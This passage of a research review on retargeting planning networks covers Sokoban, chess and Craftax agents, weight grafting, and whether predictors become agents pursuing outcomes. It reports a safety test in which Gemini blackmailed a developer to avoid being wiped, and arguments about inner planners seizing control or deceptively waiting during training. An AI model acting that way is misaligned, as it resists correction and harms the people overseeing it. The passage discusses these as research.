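*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a later study that tried to retarget an agent in the game Craftax, says that retargeting is infeasible in Sokoban. It doesn't explain why, but its reasons for choosing Craftax suggest an answer. Craftax has many goals and subgoals, while Sokoban rewards only one kind of success.

This mostly reflects how people train agents on the game. The rules allow many other goals, such as pushing every box against a wall or lining the boxes up in a row. But the network was never rewarded for any of these, so nothing in training favored storing what to do with boxes in a separate place. The goal is built into the kernels that start routes at marked squares.

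A box can be sent to a new square by marking that square in the picture, since the marked squares are in different places in every level. Editing the channels that record where the marked squares are might have the same effect, but this would probably change the network's belief, as in the maze, and not its standard. Changing the standard would require making routes start from something other than marked squares, such as squares beside a wall. Neither team describes trying this, and it might not be a small edit, because kernels that detect marked squares feed into the route-carrying channels in every layer.

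What is known about the mechanism suggests that only some of the agent's skill would survive a change of goal. The kernels that extend routes encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, which doesn't depend on the agent's goal. They illustrate Wentworth's claim that heuristics depend mainly on the environment. Other skills look more like Xu's endgame tables. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their edits seemed to fail when they would have made the agent push a box somewhere it could never leave. This caution is useful when the marked squares are elsewhere, but it would hinder an agent whose new goal was to put boxes in corners.

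### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers have also found signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine combines a search program with a neural network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network passes each position through its 15 layers only once. The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't.

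In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. To test this, the team replaced the activations at one square with activations from a slightly altered position. Across the puzzles, replacing the layer 10 activations at the third move's square reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%. A probe also identified the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

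These results concern the best line of play, so they show that the network represents future moves, but not that it compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued the work on the same network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move.

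The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In 87.3% of them, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues traced this to the late layers, which increasingly favour safe positions over aggressive ones. When the researchers steered the network against this tendency, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

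Of these experiments, this one comes closest to editing what a planner prefers. But the network's intended goal was still to win, and the edit removed a habit that interfered with it. The result also raises a problem for retargeting. If habits in the last layers can overrule a correct answer from look-ahead, the network could keep playing its usual moves even after its look-ahead had been perfectly redirected.

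### A language model in a grid

Language models can plan too, for example by choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. They also accept new goals in their instructions, so they can be used to test whether a goal given in words is represented in a single place inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text grid, with A marking the agent and G marking the goal, and asked it to choose one move at a time.

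Before the model started reasoning, its activations contained a rough map of the grid. A small neural network trained as a probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. A linear probe identified only 39% on 11×11 grids, so the map isn't stored in a simple form. The probes often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but their top prediction was on average less than two squares from the real goal, even on 15×15 grids. Walls were much less clear in the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so many of its mistakes may come from a poor map and not from pursuing the wrong goal.

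The activations also held some information about later moves. After the model reasoned, a decoder predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The team then tried to change the model's move by copying activations into the original run from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Copying them at one layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying them at every layer did, provided it was done at the words describing the grid or just before the answer.

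The success at every layer is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing all the activations for the grid's description is almost the same as giving the model a different description, and replacing all those just before the answer may only copy over a decision the model has already made. The failures don't rule out a smaller edit that works, since the team tried only three of the layers individually and called the experiments preliminary. But editing a single layer where a probe could find the goal had no effect on the move.

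### Has anyone given a planner a new goal?

We have found no study from 2026 or earlier in which researchers showed that a network had learned to search, edited its goal internally, and then saw it plan competently for the new goal, though one may exist. In Sokoban, a convincing result would be an edit that makes the agent push boxes into corners by sensible routes in levels it has never seen, and ignore the marked squares even though it can see them.

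In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks to write out the shortest path through a maze. They could reconstruct the whole maze from one network's activations for a single symbol. Their proposed next steps included retargeting the network to act sensibly towards different goals, which they had not yet done.

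Retargeting is much easier when the planner takes a goal as an explicit input. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) used networks that predict what will happen next and planners that score those predictions by their distance from a goal. Giving the planners a nearby target, taken from recorded experience, let them reach distant goals that they otherwise missed. This changes the planner's immediate target but not its final goal, and it is possible because the designers built the planner to accept a target.

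## Can changing a few weights give an agent a new goal?

A network's goal might be spread through the weights that determine how it responds to observations, rather than stored in its activations. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a 2025 project inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search, looked for goals in both places. Its author found no editable goal in the agent's activations, but redirected the agent by replacing as few as 500 of its 5 million weights.

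### Goals in the activations

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to stay alive. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of a series of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Making a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Since navigation and combat are useful for almost everything, the author hoped that the agent would learn them once and reuse them for different goals. The author trained the agent, a transformer with a record of its recent observations, by reinforcement learning for a billion steps.

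The author then trained linear probes on the activations to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make its next step obvious.

The author took this to mean that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals, but the probes can't show that. Suppose the network stored "gather wood" whenever the agent had no wood. A probe that detected this stored goal would always be right, but so would one that checked only the inventory. To tell the two apart, the author would have needed cases where the agent does different things after identical observations.

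Steering gave somewhat better evidence. The author added the probes' weights to the activations, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban, and the agent didn't pursue the other goals. But a different edit might have worked, as adding one number throughout a layer did with the Heist agent.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, explain one way steering can fail. They trained an agent in a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the goal, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. The usual steering vector here is the difference in average activations between the two routes. At the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are identical and the difference is zero. The vector therefore reflects only what the agent sees after choosing a route.

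Their alternative starts from the actions that led to reward:

*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) × ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *o*)

Here *G* is the reward that followed an action, *b* is the reward normally expected, and the last term is the direction in which to change the activations *h* to make action *a* more probable after observation *o*. If going up at the fork earned more than usual, the vector pushes the network towards going up. The unedited agent took the upper route 43% of the time, compared with 41% with the usual steering vector and 82% with the new one.

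The Craftax vectors came from probes rather than averages, so this explanation may not apply to them. Still, the result shows that an agent can be easy to steer even when standard steering vectors have no effect. It doesn't show that the agent has a new goal, since both routes lead to the same square.

### Moving weights between agents

The Craftax author had more success with weights, using a method called grafting:

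1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else. Penalise every change to the weights during this training.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the most-changed weights into the original agent and leave its other weights alone.
4. Measure how much of the new reward this agent earns, on average, over 1,000 games.

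For example, if three weights start at (0.50, −1.00, 0.20) and end at (0.51, −0.40, 0.20), grafting only the most-changed weight gives (0.50, −0.40, 0.20).

The author tried twelve rewards. Four were for killing a particular creature (cow, snail, zombie or skeleton), four for gathering a material, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Grafting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

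The penalty probably helped to make these numbers so small. It was proportional to the absolute size of each change, so moving one weight by 1 incurred the same penalty as moving 100 weights by 0.01 each. If the penalty were on squared changes, spreading the change over 100 weights would reduce it to a hundredth. The absolute penalty doesn't favor spreading changes out, so training does best by concentrating them on the weights that matter most. Nothing in ordinary training favors changing so few weights.

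### Skill localization in language models

Grafting comes from earlier work on language models. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) looked for where a model stores what it learns during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task, they then copied fewer than 8,500 of the fine-tuned weights, about 0.01% of the model, into the model as it was before fine-tuning. This recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

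They started with the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the selection to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task. This worked much better than ranking by change alone when the number of weights was very small. The Craftax study used only the ranking, which may have been enough because its penalty had already removed most of the unimportant changes.

The training algorithm also mattered. Panigrahi and colleagues found small sets of important weights in models trained with plain gradient descent, without any penalty on changes to the weights. For models trained on a single task with AdamW, a more elaborate and widely used algorithm, they found such sets only after adding that penalty. So a skill that fits in a few thousand weights after one kind of training may be spread across many more after another.

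Their experiments were about skills, and it isn't clear that the Craftax grafts change the agent's goals. The original agent could already kill cows, since the ordinary game rewards it for killing the first one. A graft might make it value cows more, make it better at finding them, or both. Any of these could explain a higher score on the cow reward.

### Which weights changed

The author retrained the agent five times for each reward, with different random game worlds, and many of the most-changed weights were the same every time. Five random selections of 25,000 weights from 5 million would almost never share even one weight. If training had found an arbitrary set of weights that happened to work, repeating it should have produced a different set.

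Different goals also shared weights, often in ways that make sense. For example, the weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar fighting and exploring. By chance, two sets of 25,000 weights would share only about 125.

The author takes the overlap between repeated runs as evidence that the weights correspond to particular goals. This is plausible, but all five runs began with the same network, and some weights may influence its actions so much that almost any new reward would change them. This could also explain part of the overlap between different goals. A better test would use the same measure to compare repeated runs for one goal with runs for different goals. The study measured the overlap among all five repeated runs but compared different goals only in pairs.

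Training for two goals can also change the same weights in different directions. If training for one goal changes a pair of weights by (1, 1) and training for another changes them by (1, −1), the overlap is complete but the directions are unrelated. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in two copies of a language model, one trained on easy tasks and the other on harder ones. The copies shared 65% of their changed weights, but the cosine between their changes was only 0.06 to 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Much of that overlap was inevitable because the training method adjusted the same parts of the model in both copies.

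### Two goals in one agent

The author also grafted the weights for two goals into the same agent, averaging any weights that both sets included. The agent then mostly pursued both goals. The author measured how much of the improvement from each single graft remained with the double graft. For instance, if a cow graft alone raised the score from 1 to 5 and the double graft scored 4, 75% of the improvement remained.

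This result is some evidence that the agent doesn't store one goal at a time in a single place. If it stored its goal the way a route planner stores a destination, averaging two goals would give a location between them. But a planner that scores outcomes could pursue both goals by adding a score for cows to a score for wood, so the result doesn't rule out planning.

Combining changes often works elsewhere, but not always. Panigrahi and colleagues took a model trained on eight tasks together, combined the weights for several of those tasks, and kept about 70% of the gains. Poupart and colleagues made separate steering vectors for three chess tactics, using a network trained to predict the moves of average human players. Applying all three at once improved the network's puzzle-solving on each tactic by at least 1.5 times as much as that tactic's own vector did. The vectors presumably help each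 other because they all push the network towards strong moves. In contrast, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that every method tested for merging language models trained by reinforcement learning made them perform worse.

### A new goal or a stronger habit?

The author concluded that the agent has partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no long-range planning that could be aimed at a new goal. On this reading, training the agent to gather coal strengthens its existing tendency to approach coal when it sees some. Turner has a similar view of the maze mouse.

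It also means the agent has no shared slot for goals. The weights for cows are specific to cows, and nobody knows how to set them to make the agent do something it has never had a reason to do, such as building a wall around every lake. Even the two most unusual rewards, for placing stone on water and on lava, were for actions that already help the agent get around.

But the study's evidence against planning is fairly weak. For example, the author didn't test whether the agent performs better with extra time to think, which was one of the clearest signs of planning in Sokoban. Making a torch requires several steps in the right order, but the original agent had already learned those steps, so a graft could make it produce torches whether or not it plans. The author called the results inconclusive on whether the agent has editable goal information. A more informative test would be to graft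 in a goal that requires familiar actions in an unfamiliar order, then see whether the agent works out the order in new worlds.

Developers can design an agent to have a goal slot. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive a commanded goal and use each experience to learn about every goal, including those they weren't pursuing. The Craftax agent always had the same reward, so its training never required it to accept a different goal.

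The author suggests that this may matter less for agents built from language models, which are trained on so much text that they may already have learned goals about anything people would want. Even then, if each goal has its own weights, someone would still have to find the right ones, which in Craftax required training the agent on the new goal first.

### Few changed weights, a lot of training

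Although the edit changes only 500 weights, finding them took 50 million steps of training, a twentieth of what the agent needed to learn the game. There are about 10²²¹⁵ ways to choose 500 weights from 5 million, even before deciding what to change them to, so nobody could have found them by trial and error. Fewer steps might have been enough for some goals, since the author used the same number for all of them.

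Grafting still relies on rewards, which retargeting was meant to avoid, and this limits what it can do for alignment. In Craftax, training on the new reward came first, and the graft only isolated what that training had changed. If the training had taught the agent the wrong goal, as happened with the mouse that went to the corner, the graft would presumably have copied that goal too.

How many numbers an edit involves and how much work it takes to find them can vary independently:

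| Edit | Size | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax agent, new rewards | 500 to 50,000 weights | 50 million steps of further training |
| RoBERTa, language tasks | Fewer than 8,500 weights | Fine-tuning, then choosing which weights to copy |
| Two-route agent, upper route | 32 activations | One update from a batch of recorded runs |
| Robot, misread instruction | 5.3 million stored numbers | A formula, with no further training |

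The robot edit comes from *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026). It raised a robot's success at a task from 19 to 102 out of 128 attempts, almost as much as giving the robot a more explicit instruction did. The edit required no training and changed only 0.16% of the robot's network, though it is still by far the largest in the table. But it corrected the robot's understanding of what someone had asked for, which is more a change of belief than a new goal. It also helped the robot put a cube to the left of a bowl but not to the right, where the robot failed all 32 attempts.

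Counts of changed weights can also mislead because rounding can hide small changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of a language model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on examples typically left less than 19% unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training only the weights that change can match or beat training all of them. This makes the change look confined to those weights.

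But *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces much of this to the way computers store the weights. In a common low-precision format, a stored weight changes only if the update is at least about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 1, that is about 0.004, so an update of 0.001 would be lost to rounding. Reinforcement learning usually makes very small updates, so most leave the stored weights unchanged, even though training computes an update for nearly every weight.

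### Blue keys and purple keys

Another project tried to make goal-related weights easier to find by repeatedly changing an agent's goal during training. The agent moved around a 4×4 grid that contained a blue key, a purple key, a key of another colour and a moving ball. In some phases of training, it received a reward close to 1 for picking up the blue key and 0.1 for any other key. In the other phases, the purple key earned the high reward instead. The agent lost 1 for hitting the ball, and the game ended as soon as it picked up a key.

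Each phase lasted about 246,000 steps. At first this was too short for the agent to learn either goal well. After many alternations, it could switch goals within a single phase, and its average reward usually reached 0.90 to 0.95 for whichever key was valuable. This happened with all ten random seeds, although some runs got worse for a while before recovering.

The researcher inferred that the network kept some structure useful for both goals, such as how to move and avoid the ball, and guessed that it stored the goal separately. The inference seems right, since the agent relearned each goal much faster than it had learned it originally. The guess has some support from Panigrahi and colleagues, who found that training a model on several tasks together produced separate sets of weights for different tasks, even with AdamW and no penalty. They speculated that having to do several tasks encourages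 this separation. If so, developers might make an agent easier to retarget by changing its goal often during training.

The next step was to compare saved copies of the network from the blue and purple phases and find the weights that held the goal. Ideally, the researcher would then have edited those weights to make the agent collect yellow keys, which neither reward had favoured. The researcher doesn't appear to have published any such result, so it is unclear whether the network had a colour setting that someone could change to yellow or separate learned behaviours for blue and purple.

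## What separates a predictor that searches from a system that pursues outcomes?

The agents in the maze, Sokoban and Craftax experiments all learned from rewards, so their training favoured actions that produce certain results. A predictor may also search, but only to forecast what someone else will do.

The difference shows when the likely action isn't the best one, as with the clumsy mouse in the first section. Suppose none of the mice in the recordings noticed a mousetrap. A predictor that understands traps should still expect the next mouse to walk into one, while a policy that pursues cheese and understands traps equally well should look for another route to the cheese.

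Here, pursuing outcomes means choosing outputs because of their likely results. *Feedback is central to agency* similarly defines agents as devices whose behaviour depends on its consequences. A car that follows a fixed list of turns may reach its destination, but it does not pursue that outcome, because it would make the same turns even if a road were closed.

It can be hard to tell whether a real system is a predictor or pursues outcomes. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* discusses a safety test in which Google's language model Gemini could blackmail a developer to avoid being wiped. A single act of blackmail fits both explanations, but they differ on what should happen when the setting changes. If Gemini pursues outcomes, it should prefer the same outcome in every setting. A predictor works out what sort of story it has been given and continues it, so it could choose differently in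 a different setting.

### The argument that one small update is enough

The first section mentioned the worry that someone or something could repurpose a predictor's search. No single source sets out every step of the argument, so this is a reconstruction:

1. Much of the data that predictors learn from records the choices of planners, such as chess players and programmers.
2. A network that can plan will predict those choices better, so training for prediction rewards planning.
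3. The recorded planners have many different goals, so a planner inside the network is most useful if it takes a goal as an input.
4. To predict a particular person, the network infers that person's goal and passes it to the planner.
5. If something fixed that input at one goal, and something carried out the resulting plans, the system would pursue that goal.
6. Fixing one input is a small change, so a predictor that searches is one small update away from pursuing outcomes.

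Planning can lower a network's prediction loss. Suppose a chess player has four plausible moves, and plays the best one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A network's loss on a move is log₂(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the move the player made. A network that can't tell which move is best gives each of them 25%, for an average loss of 2 bits. One that finds the best move by planning can give it 85% and each of the others 5%, which lowers the average loss to about 0.85 bits.

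But any other way of identifying the best move, such as a large stock of heuristics, would reduce the loss just as much. The network also has to do more than play well, because if it put all its probability on the best move, its loss would be infinite the first time the player chose a different one.

A predictor also seldom knows for certain what someone is after. It has to combine its guesses about the goal with what people do when they have that goal:

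p(move) = Σ p(goal | evidence) × p(move | goal)

If a mouse is probably after the cheese but may be heading for the corner, the network has to compute the likely moves for both goals. Retargeting it would mean setting the probability of one goal to 1. The other factor, p(move | goal), would still describe how the recorded mice pursue goals, including their mistakes. If a clumsy mouse takes the wrong turn half the time, fixing its goal at A3 would produce a mouse that heads for A3 but still takes the wrong turn half the time. To get a competent pursuer, we would also have to use the planner's output before the network adds the expected mistakes.

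This second change may also be small. The chess network in the previous section predicts the moves of average players, and steering made it better at solving puzzles. At least one predictor could therefore play better than it normally does, though this doesn't show that it searches.

### Who carries out the plan?

The closest written version of the argument is in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where Cohen and Hutter, who oppose it, restate a 2023 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. In their version, a network that can simulate humans reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere. The part with this ability will then probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and control them.

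Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions, and a description of how those actions affect the world. It then returns a plan, which does nothing by itself. Suppose the routine works out which keystrokes would get computers manufactured, by sending emails and paying from a bank account. That plan is just numbers in a machine's memory, and the argument includes no reason why any other part of the network would carry it out.

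A routine's planning could be dangerous if the actions it chose among were writes to that same memory, because returning a plan would then carry it out. But a network that predicts people has no use for such plans, because the people in its data don't act by writing to its memory.

This is a good objection to the idea that a planner inside a predictor would break out by itself. It is weaker against the reconstruction above, which treats carrying out the plan as a separate requirement, because someone outside the network can meet that requirement. If a company connects a network's predicted keystrokes to a real keyboard, the emails will go out, because the predicted keystrokes follow the plan of the person being predicted.

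Even then, the network would be pursuing a human's goal in a human way. Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a network that did so would be a terrible imitation of one. They also distinguish human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, from planning that would use every available resource, which doesn't help predict people. However, their conclusion is about human extinction, and a system can pursue much less extreme outcomes, such as getting other people's money if it accurately imitates a fraudster.

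### An agent made of answers

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by Veedrac, describes how a predictor could produce a system that pursues outcomes without any change to the predictor's weights. In the story, a very capable text predictor has no wants or memory and cannot plan beyond a single calculation. Its user asks how to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for something better, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs the code.

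The user in the story doesn't run this program. If they did, copies of the model might add ways to measure progress, handle errors and coordinate with each other, until the whole system behaved like an agent whose only goal was to make paperclips. The model itself still wouldn't want anything. It produced the program because the program was a good answer, as agents are to many questions about how to get things done.

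A commenter under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and called its claim that agency is independent of optimization power clearly false. The complaint has some merit, since the essay's story depends on a long series of improvements all going well. But the mechanism is plausible, because people already build programs that call language models repeatedly and act on the answers. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the means of acting, so none of these has to be in the network.

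This also means inspecting the network might not reveal what the whole system pursues. In the story, each copy receives the goal in a line of text.

### What prediction loss rewards

The main opposing argument is that training for prediction does not reward a network for bringing about one future rather than another. When a network learns from a fixed collection of text, the next word is already set, so no output can reduce the loss by changing what comes next.

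*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a contest about AI systems that accept correction, claims that an ideal predictor has no goal beyond its next prediction and that its probabilities don't deviate systematically from the right ones. To work towards some later result, it would have to shift its probabilities in that direction, which would make its predictions worse.

If the true probabilities are *p* and the network outputs *q*, the extra loss is

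Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*),

which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. For two equally likely words, giving them 60% and 40% adds about 0.029 bits to the average loss. Giving them 51% and 49% adds only about 0.0003 bits. Reducing the shift to a tenth therefore reduces the penalty to about a hundredth, so training discourages large biases much more strongly than small ones. A long series of small biases could still have a noticeable effect.

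The entry distinguishes goal-seeking in the text from goal-seeking by the model. If an ideal predictor continues a story about a poisoner, the text may contain a careful plan to poison someone, but the network has no stake in whether the plan works. The text could be just as dangerous to anyone who followed it. The hoped-for benefit is transparency, since a network with no stake in the plan would have no reason to hide it from people who examine its activations.

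The argument depends heavily on the predictor being ideal. A real network makes errors, and prediction loss corrects them only for inputs that resemble the training data. The entry also excludes cases where a prediction helps to make itself true, such as when depositors read a forecast of a bank run and withdraw their money. In such cases, several forecasts might be equally accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't determine which one the network should give.

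*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls it a confusion of levels to put so much weight on a network's training task. It argues that humans also learn by predicting their next sensation and still have goals. The essay is right that a training task doesn't settle what sort of computation a network will learn. But evolution also selected our ancestors for the results of their actions, and humans learn from pleasure and pain as well as from surprise, while a network trained only on fixed text gets nothing equivalent.

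Some people worry that prediction could become the outcome that a network pursues. Good prediction may require decisions about what to think about, and Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a part of the network that makes those decisions might try to gain control of humanity's resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have seen its choices affect only the calculation around it. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to form plans about the outside world. Their reply seems plausible for a network that learns from fixed data, but less so once the network's outputs affect what it learns from next.

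Cohen and Hutter give a different reply to the idea that a part of the network with its own goal might predict honestly during training and wait for a chance to act later. During training, the only useful thing this part could do is pass on the honest prediction made elsewhere in the network. A much simpler mechanism could do that, so training should gradually replace this part or give it more useful work. They say that this argument is not conclusive.

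### Asking a predictor for success

There is a simple way to get more successful actions from a predictor, which is to ask what people did on the occasions when they succeeded. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If *a* is an action, then

p(*a* | success) = p(*a*) × p(success | *a*) / p(success).

The denominator is the same for every action, so p(*a* | success) is proportional to p(*a*) × p(success | *a*). The predictor's probability of choosing an action therefore depends on both how often people do it and how well it works.

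For example, suppose people take one action 90% of the time out of habit, and it succeeds 20% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they take a different action, which succeeds 80% of the time. They succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The better action accounts for 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, of the successes.

A predictor conditioned on success therefore takes the better action 31% of the time and succeeds 38% of the time, up from 26%. A maximizer would always take the better action and succeed 80% of the time. The predictor still usually takes the worse action because most of the people who succeeded took it too.

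Someone could then repeatedly let the predictor act, keep only its successful attempts, and train it to predict those. The odds of the better action start at 1 to 9, and each round would multiply them by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Rounds of retraining on successes | Chance of the better action | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
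| 4 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

After *k* rounds of conditioning on success, the probability of an action is proportional to p(*a*) × p(success | *a*)ᵏ, so the original probability p(*a*) matters less and less as *k* grows. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for tasks with many steps. If the original policy gives every action some probability in every situation, repeated conditioning on success converges to a policy that is as successful as possible. The proof assumes a finite task that ends in success or failure. The original policy must give every action some probability because conditioning can't raise a probability of zero.

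The training loss in these rounds is ordinary prediction loss, and the pressure towards success comes entirely from discarding the failures. The opposing case is therefore right that prediction loss on a fixed record creates no preference for success, but the same loss can produce a system that pursues success almost perfectly if someone keeps choosing the data by results.

Training with rewards can produce the same result. Developers often reward a language model for good answers while penalizing it for departing from the original predictor. Suppose the reward for an action is log p(success | *a*), and the penalty is λ times the divergence between the new policy and the old, measured in the same way as the extra loss above. The best policy is then proportional to p(*a*) × p(success | *a*)^(1/λ). With λ = 1, this is the predictor conditioned once on success, and with λ = ¼, it is the predictor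 conditioned four times. As λ approaches zero, the policy becomes the maximizer. In this example at least, lowering the penalty moves the system continuously from prediction to maximization.

### Decision Transformers

The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a predictor built for this kind of request. It trains on recordings of play in which each step includes the total reward the player went on to collect, the situation and the action. The network learns to predict the action from the rest. To use it as an agent, someone enters the total reward they want and carries out the action the network predicts. After each step, they subtract any reward they received from the total they entered, and the network predicts the next action.

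Someone can therefore retarget the network by changing an input, without editing its weights or activations. It should play like a weak player if they enter a low total and like a strong player if they enter a high one. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* compares the total to a skill level in chess and says such a network can even play somewhat better than any player in its data.

When we enter a high target result, the network predicts what people did before getting that result, which can differ from the choice that does best on average. Suppose half the recorded players took a guaranteed £90, and the other half took a gamble with a 1% chance of £100 and otherwise nothing. If we enter £100, a perfect predictor always gambles, because only gamblers got £100. It wins £1 on average, when it could have taken the guaranteed £90.

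The same method can work with other labels. The contest entry suggests attaching separate scores for niceness and correctness to training examples, so that a user could ask for an answer that is very nice and almost entirely wrong. But people have to label the data for each quality first. If nobody has marked which players tried to lose their pawns, a chess predictor has no input for requesting that kind of play.

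A Decision Transformer doesn't need to search either, since it could learn which moves are common in high-scoring games. It shows that a predictor can accept a target, but not whether the predictor plans how to reach it.

### Why predictors make poor agents

Douglas and colleagues use two kinds of mistake to show that a perfect predictor can still be a poor agent. A larger network or more of the same data doesn't fix either kind.

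In the first kind, the predictor treats its own actions as evidence about things it can't see. Suppose a trader always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and a predictor sees only the trades and profits. It learns that buying and selling both lead to profit, which is true for the trader. When the predictor trades for itself, it buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way, but profits only half the time. Pedro Ortega and colleagues had earlier called this an auto-suggestive delusion. A language model may do something similar when it guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell, then treats its own guess as evidence and becomes more confident.

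Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed. The expert players in the training data knew the whole code, so they never had to try a switch twice. A small network that learned from them was much too confident that the lock would open after it had set the last five switches. The gap between its predictions and the truth was 1.39 on the team's measure. When they retrained it on its own games, with the failures labelled, the gap fell to 0.18.

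Retraining corrected the network's predictions but barely raised its success rate, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Learning from experts was still very useful, since a network trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

The second kind of mistake concerns the predictor's own future moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses.

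The best strategy is to play three diamonds. But suppose the predictor has learned from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only a quarter of the time, because they have to choose two more diamonds. After a first heart, they win half the time. So two thirds of winning games start with a heart, and a predictor conditioned on winning starts with a heart just as often.

This is odd because the conditioned predictor would play perfectly after a diamond. Winning games that start with a diamond always continue with two more, so the predictor would play two more as well. It avoids the diamond because the players in its data would probably have made a mistake afterwards. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

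Retraining the predictor on its own winning games fixes this. After that, a first diamond always leads to a win and a first heart still wins half the time, so each further round of retraining doubles the odds that the predictor starts with a diamond. Its chance of doing so rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

The team also tried this in noughts and crosses, with a network trained on all 255,168 possible games. They conditioned it on winning, recorded 10,000 of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it on those games. They did this twice. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

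| | Moves first, asked to win | Moves first, not asked | Moves second, asked to win | Moves second, not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

After retraining, the network's play when it moved first and wasn't asked to win improved from 0.57 to 0.77, which is better than it had originally played when asked to win. When it moved second and wasn't asked to win, its play didn't improve at all. The network always moved first in the retraining games, so it seems to have learned that a player who moves first usually plays well, rather than acquiring a general drive to win.

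The incoherence in these networks didn't fall steadily, and after two rounds it was slightly higher for the first player than at the start. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that incoherence disappears in the long run, and two rounds are far from that limit.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that people might keep these weaknesses to limit what a powerful predictor can do as an agent. Developers would then have to avoid much of what they do now, since they routinely train language models on the models' own outputs.

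### What a good agent must know

The trader example shows that a predictor may know what usually follows an action without knowing what would follow if it took the action itself. An agent needs the second kind of knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must have it.

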